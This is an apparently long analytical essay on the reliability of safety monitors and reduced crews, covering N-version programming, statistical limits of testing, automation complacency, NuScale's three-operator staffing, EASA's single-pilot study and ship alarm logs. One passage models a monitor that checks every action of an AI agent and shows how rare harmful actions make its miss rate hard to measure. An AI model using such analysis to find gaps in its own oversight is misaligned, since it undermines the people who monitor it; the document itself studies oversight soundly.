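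The best argument for pairing a machine with a person is that each can catch what the other misses. Suppose 98% of faults show on the instruments and the other 2% only as a smell or a noise. The monitor catches every fault that shows on the instruments and no others. The watchkeeper notices every smell and noise but, through inattention, misses about 5% of the instrument readings. Their separate miss rates are again 2% and 5%, but together they miss nothing, and removing the watchkeeper would multiply the losses by six.

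Improvement can reduce such differences. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the theory to software versions that developers debug over time, and examines the trade-off between making each version more reliable and keeping the versions diverse. A shipowner could run into the same problem by using one list of known faults to set the alarms and train the engineers. The alarms and the engineers would both get better at catching the listed faults, but they could still both miss faults that aren't on the list.

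Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests and then ran on a million more tests. The right answers came from a further version that had already been through several million tests.

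Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were errors of reasoning that several people made separately. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent on paper but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot a special case when working out whether three points lie on a straight line. The common failures Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with the others.

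The experiment covered one problem, with programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. Butler and Finelli (1993) report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that experiments by other researchers confirmed the finding. Littlewood and Strigini interpret the same experiments as showing that several versions are more reliable than one, but by much less than independence would imply.

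The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Eckhardt and Lee's result still applies. Versions sampled separately from one model come from a single population, so if the model is more likely to make errors on some inputs than on others, the versions will tend to fail together.

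Analysts therefore can't calculate the risk by measuring a safety monitor on its own and multiplying its failure rate by that of the system it monitors. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) make this point about self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. A monitor's effectiveness depends on which dangerous situations a particular car gets into, so it has to be estimated for the monitor and the car together.

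### Faults that hide until the next test

The imaginary monitor has a 2% miss rate when it is working, but it may also have failed without anybody knowing, like the oil-pressure sensor stuck at a normal reading.

If such failures occur at a rate λ and the crew tests the sensor at intervals of T, the sensor will fail about λT times per interval. A failure is as likely to come early in the interval as late, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The proportion of time that the sensor spends dead is therefore:

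average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

The approximation is good when λT is well below one. It assumes that the test always reveals the fault and that the repair is immediate.

Suppose the sensor sticks once in 20 years on average, so that λ is 0.05 a year. With a yearly test, it is stuck 2.5% of the time, which is more than the working monitor's miss rate of 2%. If every fault on the imaginary ship depended on one sensor of this kind, the monitor's overall miss rate would rise to about 4.5%, and losses without a watch would rise from 0.30 to 0.54 a year. That would remove nearly all of the monitor's advantage over the old watch. A monthly test would bring the losses down to about 0.32.

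A broken wire that sets off an alarm at once has an exposure of minutes, which is why failsafe alarm circuits are so valuable. Exposure is longest for faults that the test can't find, such as a blockage in the pipe that brings oil to the sensor. For that fault, T is the time between pipe cleanings, whatever the test schedule.

A second sensor helps a great deal, though slightly less than multiplying the probabilities suggests. Two sensors that are each dead 2.5% of the time would both be dead 0.063% of the time if their states were independent. If the crew tests both on the same day, this rises by a third to 0.083%, because both are most likely to be dead just before the test. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies here, with time since the last test in place of difficulty. Testing the sensors six months apart lowers the figure to 0.052% and takes no extra work.

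### What a clean trial proves

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. For all but small n, this comes to:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate, hours can replace trials.

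A classification society's sea trial commonly provides at most six hours of running without a failure. That puts an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/6 an hour, or about one failure every two hours. A plant that broke down every two hours on average would still pass such a trial once in twenty attempts. The Coast Guard's six-month trial lowers the limit to roughly one failure every two months. The true rate could be far lower than either limit.

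Misses, however, should be counted per fault rather than per hour, because a monitor can miss a fault only when there is one. The imaginary ship has ten faults a year, so a six-month trial would include about five. If the monitor caught all five, its miss rate could still be as high as 45% by the exact formula. Bounding the rate below the old watch's 5% would take 59 faults without a miss, or about six years at sea. Bounding it below 2% would take 149 faults without a miss, or about fifteen years.

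One way to speed this up is to create faults on purpose, dozens in a day, as testers do in design verification. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that test results predict performance in service only if the test cases are statistically representative of what happens there, and a tester can only create faults that somebody has thought of. The other way is to combine the records of many ships. Thirty ships with the same monitor would meet about 150 faults in six months, although the monitor on a badly maintained ship could perform far worse than the combined figure suggests.

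According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly for the highest safety level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

### Where testing runs out

The difficulty is clear in civil aviation, which commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini show that this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

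They then asked what a clean test could say about a requirement like that. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, so an observer would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running for a billion more.

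Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a different statistical method. They considered a system that should fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Seeing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early and the rest take longer and longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total test time by the 40th failure was 22 times the mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. They also cite evidence from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

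Testing several moderately reliable parts and multiplying their failure rates avoids this problem only if the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli worked through a case in which three versions of a program, each failing once in a million executions, run once a second for an hour and the system takes the majority vote. The chance of a system failure in that hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but without independence it could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

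Testing can't close that gap, because the formula uses the joint failure rate directly, without multiplying it by anything small. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Anyone who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low. An experiment can disprove independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but no feasible experiment can establish it for a system that has to be extremely reliable.

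These results rule out less for ships than for airliners. In the imaginary engine room, the monitor and watch together miss 1% of faults. Checking a rate of that size would take about 300 faults, which thirty ships would have in a year. Operators with good service records could therefore check the miss rate for ordinary faults, such as failing pumps. This is much harder for rare disasters, such as a fire that starts while the detector is broken and nobody is there to smell it. A fleet may operate for decades without one, and that clean record would be little evidence of how large the risk is.

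### Counting what people knew beforehand

Testers always know something about a monitor before its trial. The manufacturer has built others, reviewers have examined the design, and similar equipment has a record at sea. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with the trial results. Analysts use the prior evidence to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities after each result.

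Littlewood and Strigini judged in 1993 that combining a development method's good record with a long failure-free test of the product gives only modestly more confidence than either does alone. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the next product falls short.

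Later work has made the approach more useful. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) laid the groundwork for what is now called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value, then calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

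Prior confidence in a system can greatly reduce the testing needed. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than the average US driver. Bishop and colleagues report that this falls to 69 million miles for an assessor who begins 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the average driver. Even with such a strong initial belief, the assessor would still need a great deal of driving data.

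The method suits the imaginary ship better because the target is much easier. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the monitor misses no more than 2% of faults, and has no idea how bad it might be otherwise. Before the trial, the worst-case chance that it misses the next fault is 21.6%, since the assessor can't rule out a monitor that never works. After the six-month trial, in which it catches all five faults, the worst case falls to about 3.5%. This is better than the old watch, whereas the 3/n approach couldn't rule out a miss rate of 45% from the same trial. But an assessor who was only 50% confident at the start would end up with a worst case of 6.8%, which is worse than the old watch. The case for the crew cut therefore depends on whether the evidence from before the trial supports 80% confidence.

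Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the amount of testing needed can depend heavily on details of the assessor's starting belief. They asked how many demands software must handle without failure to justify 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46 correctly. The answer is 4,602 if the assessor starts by treating every failure probability from zero to one as equally likely. It rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000 if the assessor commits only to parts of that belief and assumes the worst case for the rest. Under some starting beliefs, after a single failure, no amount of further failure-free operation can justify that confidence.

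Doubt about the safety case itself can also outweigh the number it contains. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple upper bound:

risk ≤ P(claim is right) × claimed failure rate + P(claim is wrong) × worst plausible failure rate

If an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and believes that it can't be worse than once in a thousand, the upper bound on the chance of failure per use is about one in 100,000. Almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so lowering the claimed rate further would make almost no difference. Better evidence that the claim is right would help, as would a backup that limits the damage if it's wrong.

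### When harmful events are rare

The calculation of losses leaves out false alarms. They matter little if most alarms are real, but they matter more when a monitor checks a huge number of mostly harmless events, because most of its alarms may then be false.

Suppose a monitor checks every action of an AI agent, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented too. In a million actions, the results are:

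| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. The monitor is still useful, because an action it flags is about 90 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But a person who checks the alarms will find nothing wrong in more than 99 out of 100. At two minutes each, checking all the alarms to find the 90 harmful actions would take over 330 hours.

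Catching more of the harmful actions would hardly change the proportion of alarms that are right, which would be only 1% even with perfect detection. For half of the alarms to be right at the present detection rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless action in 11,000, compared with 1 in 100 now. Requiring a second monitor to flag the same action before the alarm sounds could achieve much of this reduction. If the two monitors were statistically independent and had the same error rates, about 45% of alarms would be right, and they would catch 81 of the harmful actions instead of 90. But the monitors may well flag many of the same harmless actions, which would greatly reduce the benefit.

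Overall accuracy is a misleading score in this setting. The monitor classifies 99.0% of actions correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined a related problem in records of self-driving cars. In their example, a safety monitor decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene, and makes two misses and two false alarms in 50,000 decisions. A log that shows only "four errors" could equally describe four misses. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

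The miss rate is also hard to measure because harmful actions are rare. A random sample of 10,000 actions contains one harmful action on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Even a monitor that never missed would have to be tested on 29 harmful actions before the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate fell below 10%, and finding that many would take about 290,000 actions. Someone would also have to decide correctly which actions were harmful. Salako and Muhammad point out that this is hardest when the monitor intervenes, because a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually with a simulation that can be wrong.

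## Experiments on people who watch automation and on smaller crews

The calculations for the imaginary engine room used a fixed 5% miss rate for the watchkeeper, with or without a monitor. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people keep watch when almost nothing happens, and how their behavior changes when a machine does most of the watching. More recently, companies and regulators have put whole crews into simulators to find out whether fewer people can do the job.

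### Attention on a quiet watch

During the Second World War, British aircraft used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The operators were well trained and highly motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they were on watch, according to *Workload Transition*, a review of research on crews whose work suddenly becomes demanding. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

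In Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, a person sat alone for two hours watching a pointer on a blank dial. The pointer moved one step each second, but 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps. The watcher had to press a key at each double jump, which was easy to see for anyone paying attention. People missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, after which the miss rate stayed roughly level. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Mackworth prevented it by giving people a rest every half-hour, or by telling them after each signal whether they had caught it.

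A watch at sea commonly lasts four hours, so most of it comes after the point at which Mackworth's watchers got worse. The old engine-room watch, with its rounds and repairs, was nothing like his Clock Test. Automation turned that varied job into one that people do badly, because an engineer who sits alone in the control centre of a minimally attended plant does work much closer to the test.

### Bainbridge's argument

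Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this problem comes with automation itself. Designers automate a job because they think people are slow or unreliable at it, but they leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

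Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect trouble when an operator takes over from automation. Skill at running a plant by hand fades without practice. An operator who hasn't been controlling the plant has only a vague idea of what it has been doing. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary running. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as a bilge pump hides a leak by keeping pace with it. She concluded that the most successful automation, which almost never needs manual intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

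If she was right, a shipowner should spend some of the saved wages on training the engineers who remain. She made an argument rather than running an experiment, but experimenters could test its predictions. It implies that people will be bad at noticing when normally reliable automation fails, and that they will recover less well the more the automation had been doing for them.

### When the automation is usually right

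Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the prediction about noticing. Forty people worked through half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, they steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed to correct an abnormal reading, and the person had to notice the failure and step in.

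For some participants, the automation consistently dealt with 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. For others it consistently dealt with 9, and for the rest it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with consistent automation caught about a third of its failures, while those whose automation kept changing caught about four-fifths. The consistency of the automation mattered more than its quality. Researchers call this over-reliance "complacency", though laziness may not be the cause.

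When watching the gauges was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So people with too much to do seem to shift their attention away from automation that appears to be working, which is sensible until it fails. A watchkeeper's other duties therefore affect how useful the watch is as a backup. Mackworth's watchers had only one task and still got worse, but their sessions were four times as long.

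These detection rates can go into the formula for the imaginary ship. If a watchkeeper caught only a third of the monitor's misses, the ship would have about 0.18 losses a year with both watchkeeper and monitor in place, and removing the watch would multiply that by 1.6. If the watchkeeper caught four-fifths, the ship would have about 0.09 losses a year, and removing the watch would multiply that by 3.3. Nobody knows whether the laboratory rates hold at sea. But the more a crew relies on its monitor, the less removing the watch would increase losses, which strengthens the case for an unattended engine room.

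Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and found complacency in experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't overcome it. They also found that automation bias, in which people follow a machine's bad advice or fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them, affected teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. A human check can therefore introduce errors of its own. In one experiment on computer-aided diagnosis, by Friedman and colleagues, clinicians gave up their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases.

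### How good an alarm has to be

In the gauge experiment, nothing told people that the automation had failed. Most monitors do raise alarms, but some are false, and a person has to decide whether to believe them. Wickens and Dixon (2007) asked how accurate such an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They took 35 results from about 20 earlier studies and plotted each aid's benefit or harm against its reliability, the proportion of its judgements that were right. The fitted line crossed from harm to benefit at about 70% reliability.

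Bad alarms can do harm because people often don't ignore them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) puts the reliability threshold nearer 75% and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability mattered most under a heavy workload, presumably because busy people have little attention left for checking.

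The same paper on alerting also reports that when the aid is more reliable than the person, the two together do better than the person alone, but worse than if the person had accepted all of the aid's reports. This is a reason not to keep a person in the loop for the sake of it. However, the result holds only for the mixture of faults in those experiments, and a person who can smell hot oil may notice a fault that no sensor would detect.

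The 70% figure is an average over very different tasks, and the two 2007 papers give values five points apart. Reliability is also hard to measure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked in the same kind of research for an accuracy standard for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. According to the FAA technical note, the software can show very high or very low accuracy depending on how the analyst measures it.

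A bigger problem is that faults are common in these experiments but rare in service. Suppose a monitor checks the imaginary ship's machinery once an hour and is right 70% of the time, whether or not there is a fault. In a year with ten faults, it would catch seven and raise about 2,600 false alarms, or seven a day. At 99.9% accuracy, nearly half of its alarms would still be false. The threshold is therefore useless as a specification for an engine room, where crews can face far more alarms than they can usefully answer.

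Overall reliability also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms made people less ready to respond to an alarm and less ready to trust the system when it was silent, while misses affected only their trust when it was silent. Two monitors with the same overall reliability can therefore affect a crew quite differently, and the one with more false alarms may harm the crew's response more.

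### Why more automation makes recovery harder

Bainbridge's other prediction concerns how much the automation does. Psychologists divide its work into four stages: collecting information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An oil-pressure gauge in the control centre collects information, and an alarm that reports low pressure interprets it. A system that recommends starting the standby pump also chooses an action, and one that starts the pump performs all four stages.

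Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Since the original papers rarely reported effect sizes, they ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

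| Measure | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while it worked but worsened it when people had to take over. In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues attribute this to a loss of awareness, because people no longer need to keep track of the plant when a machine chooses the actions for them. Consistent with this, they found the sharpest trade-off in experiments where the automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions. The correlation between the degree of automation and recovery by hand was −0.90 in those experiments, but this figure deserves caution because there were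 only two of them, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both.

A ship with an unattended engine room is well past that boundary, since its equipment starts pumps and stops engines automatically. If the result applies at sea, engineers will recover worst from the faults that the automation normally handles for them. The analysis can't show how much worse, because ranks show only the direction of a difference.

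Some researchers doubt that the result applies to real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that nobody can deduce how complex systems behave from laboratory data, because simple and complex systems differ in kind and not just in degree. They later tested licensed operators in a nuclear power station simulator and didn't find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the study wasn't a proper test of it. There is little evidence to settle the dispute, since most of the 18 experiments used students and only three used experts in a realistic simulation.

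*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on cars as also mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload, and others found about the same level as in manual driving.

### A failure every five minutes

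Even the better automation in the 1993 gauge experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. The imaginary ship has ten faults a year, and its monitor misses 2% of them, or one every five years. A participant therefore encountered as many automation failures in an hour as a watchkeeper on that ship would in 60 years.

Experiments on people who watch automation need frequent failures, because otherwise they would take decades. But people who have just seen the automation fail will look for the next failure, which changes what the experiment measures. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, dealt with this by studying the first failure after a long run of correct operation, and by comparing wrong advice with missing advice. This is much more realistic, but each participant can provide only one first failure,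 and people who volunteer for an experiment on automation probably still suspect that something will go wrong.

For these reasons, laboratory experiments may underestimate how much a crew relies on a monitor that hasn't failed in years. They could also exaggerate the problem, because a student has nothing to lose by missing a gauge, while an engineer on a real watch could lose the ship and can get up and look at the machine. Yet the wartime radar operators still missed submarines, even though they had every reason to stay alert. The laboratory findings are good evidence that people become less attentive, but they are a poor guide to how often a particular crew will miss faults.

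A two-hour test also can't show what happens to skills over two years without practice, or how a crew behaves once it is used to answering the same alarm every night.

### Three operators for twelve reactors

Tests of whole crews are more realistic because trained people work together in a replica of the control room. The American company NuScale has designed a power station with up to 12 small reactors, all run from one control room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally requires a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, so a full station would need up to 12 operators. NuScale first proposed six licensed operators in total, then three. The NRC accepted three in a safety evaluation that NuScale (2021) published with the approved staffing plan.

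At least two of the three must hold a senior operator's licence. The plan also abolishes the shift technical adviser, an engineer whom the NRC added to each shift after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The adviser's job was to give the crew an independent opinion of what was happening.

NuScale's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) describes the test of the smaller crew, which took place in a simulator in Oregon in May 2019. Two crews of three each worked through three scenarios, so there were six runs in all. The scenarios went beyond the accidents that the station's design has to withstand:

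- A module suffered core damage that the crew could do nothing to prevent. NuScale chose this to put the operators under stress.
- A module had a serious accident of a kind that can occur at low power or during a shutdown, while other events on a second module added to the work.
- One event affected every module, and the crew had to shut down all the affected ones by hand.

NuScale also built failures of the automation into the tests. To pass, a crew had to complete the listed safety tasks within their time limits and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the malfunction that called for one. Observers measured workload and quizzed the operators on the state of the plant, but used these results to look for problems rather than to decide which crews passed.

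Both crews passed every run. They left one task unfinished, an administrative job with no time limit that they put aside to deal with a fault on another module. Average workload ranged from 10 to 28 across operator positions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest single score was 80, for a supervisor's frustration during the scenario with unavoidable core damage. The operators' answers about the plant were 97% correct on average.

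Before the main test, the three-person crews rehearsed with scenarios that NuScale had used years earlier for crews of six. They finished all the timed tasks within the limits, reported a workload similar to that of the larger crews and scored the same 93% on awareness of the plant. This was the most informative comparison and the closest to a direct test of equivalence. It wasn't strict, because these operators had already taken part in another round of validation and NuScale had not tightly controlled access to the old scenarios.

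Six successful runs are also too few to rule out frequent failures. By the method used for trials without a failure, they are compatible with crews failing up to 39% of such scenarios, even if the runs are treated as independent. They weren't independent, because only two crews took part. The operators knew that each session would include a problem, so the test couldn't show how alert three people would be late in an uneventful night shift. NuScale couldn't check the simulator against a real station either, because none existed.

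The reactor's design is the main justification for the NRC's decision, which would have been hard to defend on the simulator evidence alone. In the accidents that the station must be able to withstand, safety doesn't depend on the operators doing anything. In the rarer accidents beyond those, only two human actions matter, and one person can do either of them from the control room. The NRC allowed the smaller crew on the condition that the design keeps these features, so a design that relied more on its operators would need a new assessment.

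In its letter *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, endorsed the plan partly because no operator has to intervene for 72 hours in any of those design accidents. The committee still had two concerns similar to Bainbridge's. It warned that the computer-driven displays could make operators over-confident, and wanted drills in which the displays failed partially and confusingly as well as completely. It also recommended extra independent engineering expertise during the first start-up, until operators had experience of running several modules.

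The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*, which covers a later version of the station, now lists the staffing plan as approved. When NRC staff reviewed that version's control room, its detailed design was not yet complete, so a future operator still has to show that the finished room has the features the smaller crew depends on.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider something similar for airliners. The EASA project examined two proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft would have only one pilot for the whole flight. The manufacturers argued that better automation could make up for the missing pilot, and EASA required that flights remain as safe as they are with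 two.

Researchers at the Dutch and German aerospace centres studied the proposals for EASA. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines a survey of pilots, reviews of earlier research and two experiments in airliner simulators, one on sleep and fatigue and the other on equipment failures. The rest period in these experiments lasted 150 minutes, including time for the resting pilot to wake up properly and hear what had happened. European guidance already lets one pilot nap while the other flies, but only for up to 45 minutes.

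In the fatigue experiment, 80% of the crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In the experiment on failures, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned and the two went through the decision together.

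In one result that did not count against the proposal, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. The resting pilot had been awake and back in the cockpit for only a few minutes when the fire started, but the test still left out the most dangerous case, a fire that starts while one pilot is asleep. Rutten and colleagues also warn that the fatigue experiment had few participants.

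Much of Rutten and colleagues' analysis concerns the second pilot's role as a monitor of the first. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took a minute and a half on average to notice that a colleague had subtly stopped functioning, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect this as well. A camera can detect closing eyes, but a colleague can also notice odd decisions, sweating or a change of skin colour, and can ask what is wrong. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes, but that would be too late in many emergencies, and some cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

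They found no replacement for cross-checking either. Software could check some predictable tasks, but pilots flying alone would have to check most of their own decisions, and people are poor at catching their own mistakes.

Waking the other pilot also takes time. Earlier research had found that people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. The fatigue experiment didn't detect an effect of sleep inertia on the crews' performance, but several pilots in the experiment on failures thought that waiting for a fixed recovery period was unrealistic in an emergency. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have about 15 seconds to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

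Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA took the same view of flying with one pilot in today's cockpits and said it would need more research and new technology before going further. This judgement is about the evidence and doesn't establish how much more dangerous the flights would be. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot, so nobody could test whether those systems worked.

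The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further in a paper for the UN's civil aviation agency, arguing that automation can't compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The study doesn't support a claim that general. Pilots also have jobs at stake, just as manufacturers have aircraft to sell. But the federation is right that the burden of proof is on those who want the smaller crew.

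### Why the two regulators decided differently

Both regulators required the smaller crew to be about as safe as the existing arrangement, and neither had nearly enough simulator runs to measure a small difference in risk. The two cases differed mainly in what would happen if the crew failed.

A NuScale module can shut itself down and cool without human help, so a crew that misunderstands an accident has up to three days to recover from many of its mistakes. The simulator tests only had to show that three people weren't overwhelmed. An airliner has no comparable failsafe state. An autopilot can keep it stable for a while, but someone still has to deal with smoke, a fuel leak or a sick passenger and then land. The airliner experiments therefore had to show that one pilot would respond about as well as two, which is much harder to prove.

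The reduced crews also differ. Three NuScale operators are on duty together, and the second senior operator can check the supervisor's decisions, although the plan lets one of the three be elsewhere on the site. A solo pilot has nobody to check their decisions. The NRC could also examine the actual control room design and watch recordings of crews using it, while EASA's researchers had to assess equipment that the manufacturers hadn't described.

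An engine-room emergency can resemble either case. A standby oil pump gives the engineer time, as the reactor's design does for its operators, but a fire or a loss of propulsion near rocks is more like the emergency in the air. At three in the morning, the engineer who responds has just woken up. The alarm system checks only that somebody answers in time, and if sleep inertia lasts as long as the research suggests, the engineer may still be thinking slowly when making the first decisions.

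## Records from ships in service: alarm logs and crew cuts

Alarm systems keep logs, so researchers can count how often an engineer on an unattended ship might get a call like that one. Lloyd's Register (LR), a British classification society, has collected such logs from ships in ordinary service. The US Navy provides a different kind of record because it cut the crews of its cruisers and destroyers after 2001 and has been dealing with the results since. Neither record is a controlled comparison of ships with and without a watch, but both cover years at sea, whereas the experiments on crews covered hours in a simulator.

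### Eleven ships and 40 million events

Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, analysed more than 40 million logged events from the automation systems of 11 ships. They also surveyed 65 officers (34 engineers and 31 navigators) on 15 ships run by ten companies.

The researchers chose ships with good safety performance, reasoning that any trouble on the best ships would probably exist on the others too. That is plausible for worse-run ships of the same kind. But most of the owners were large multinational companies, and the 11 ships included three cruise ships and four passenger ferries, which have a lot of equipment that can raise alarms. None was a container ship or a bulk carrier. Lloyd's Register sells advice on managing alarms, so it benefits if owners think they have a problem, although the counts come from the ships' own logs.

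Accounts of the study differ on how much data it used. The 2025 paper gives more than 2,000 hours, but Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) gives more than 2,000 days. So does MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026), which covers the full report that Lloyd's Register published in January 2026. The figure in days must be right, because one table in the 2025 paper covers 12 months on a single ship, or 8,760 hours, and *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), the first volume of the research, reports more than 12 years of collected logs.

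### Alarms at night

Five of the 11 ships had approval to run with an unattended engine room, or something equivalent. The 2025 paper gives these results for them:

| Ship | Nights with at least one alarm (10 pm to 6 am) | Most alarms in any ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical tanker | 94% | 79 |
| Passenger and vehicle ferry | 91% | 73 |
| Vehicle carrier | 83% | 282 |
| Product tanker | 38% | 21 |
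| Offshore supply ship | 30% | 52 |

The paper's text gives the average share of disrupted nights as about 63%, and the later publications repeat that figure, but the five percentages in the paper's table average 67%. Giving more weight to ships with longer logs might explain the gap, though the paper doesn't mention any weighting. The spread matters more than the average, since three ships had an alarm on more than four nights in five and the other two on roughly one night in three.

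Schliemann-Haug and colleagues also divided the logs into intervals of four to six hours, the length of the sea trial these ships must pass before approval. They suggested that 95% of these intervals should be free of alarms. In service, between 38% and 84% contained at least one alarm, depending on the ship. A trial repeated at a random time on the worst ship would have had about a one in six chance of finishing without an alarm.

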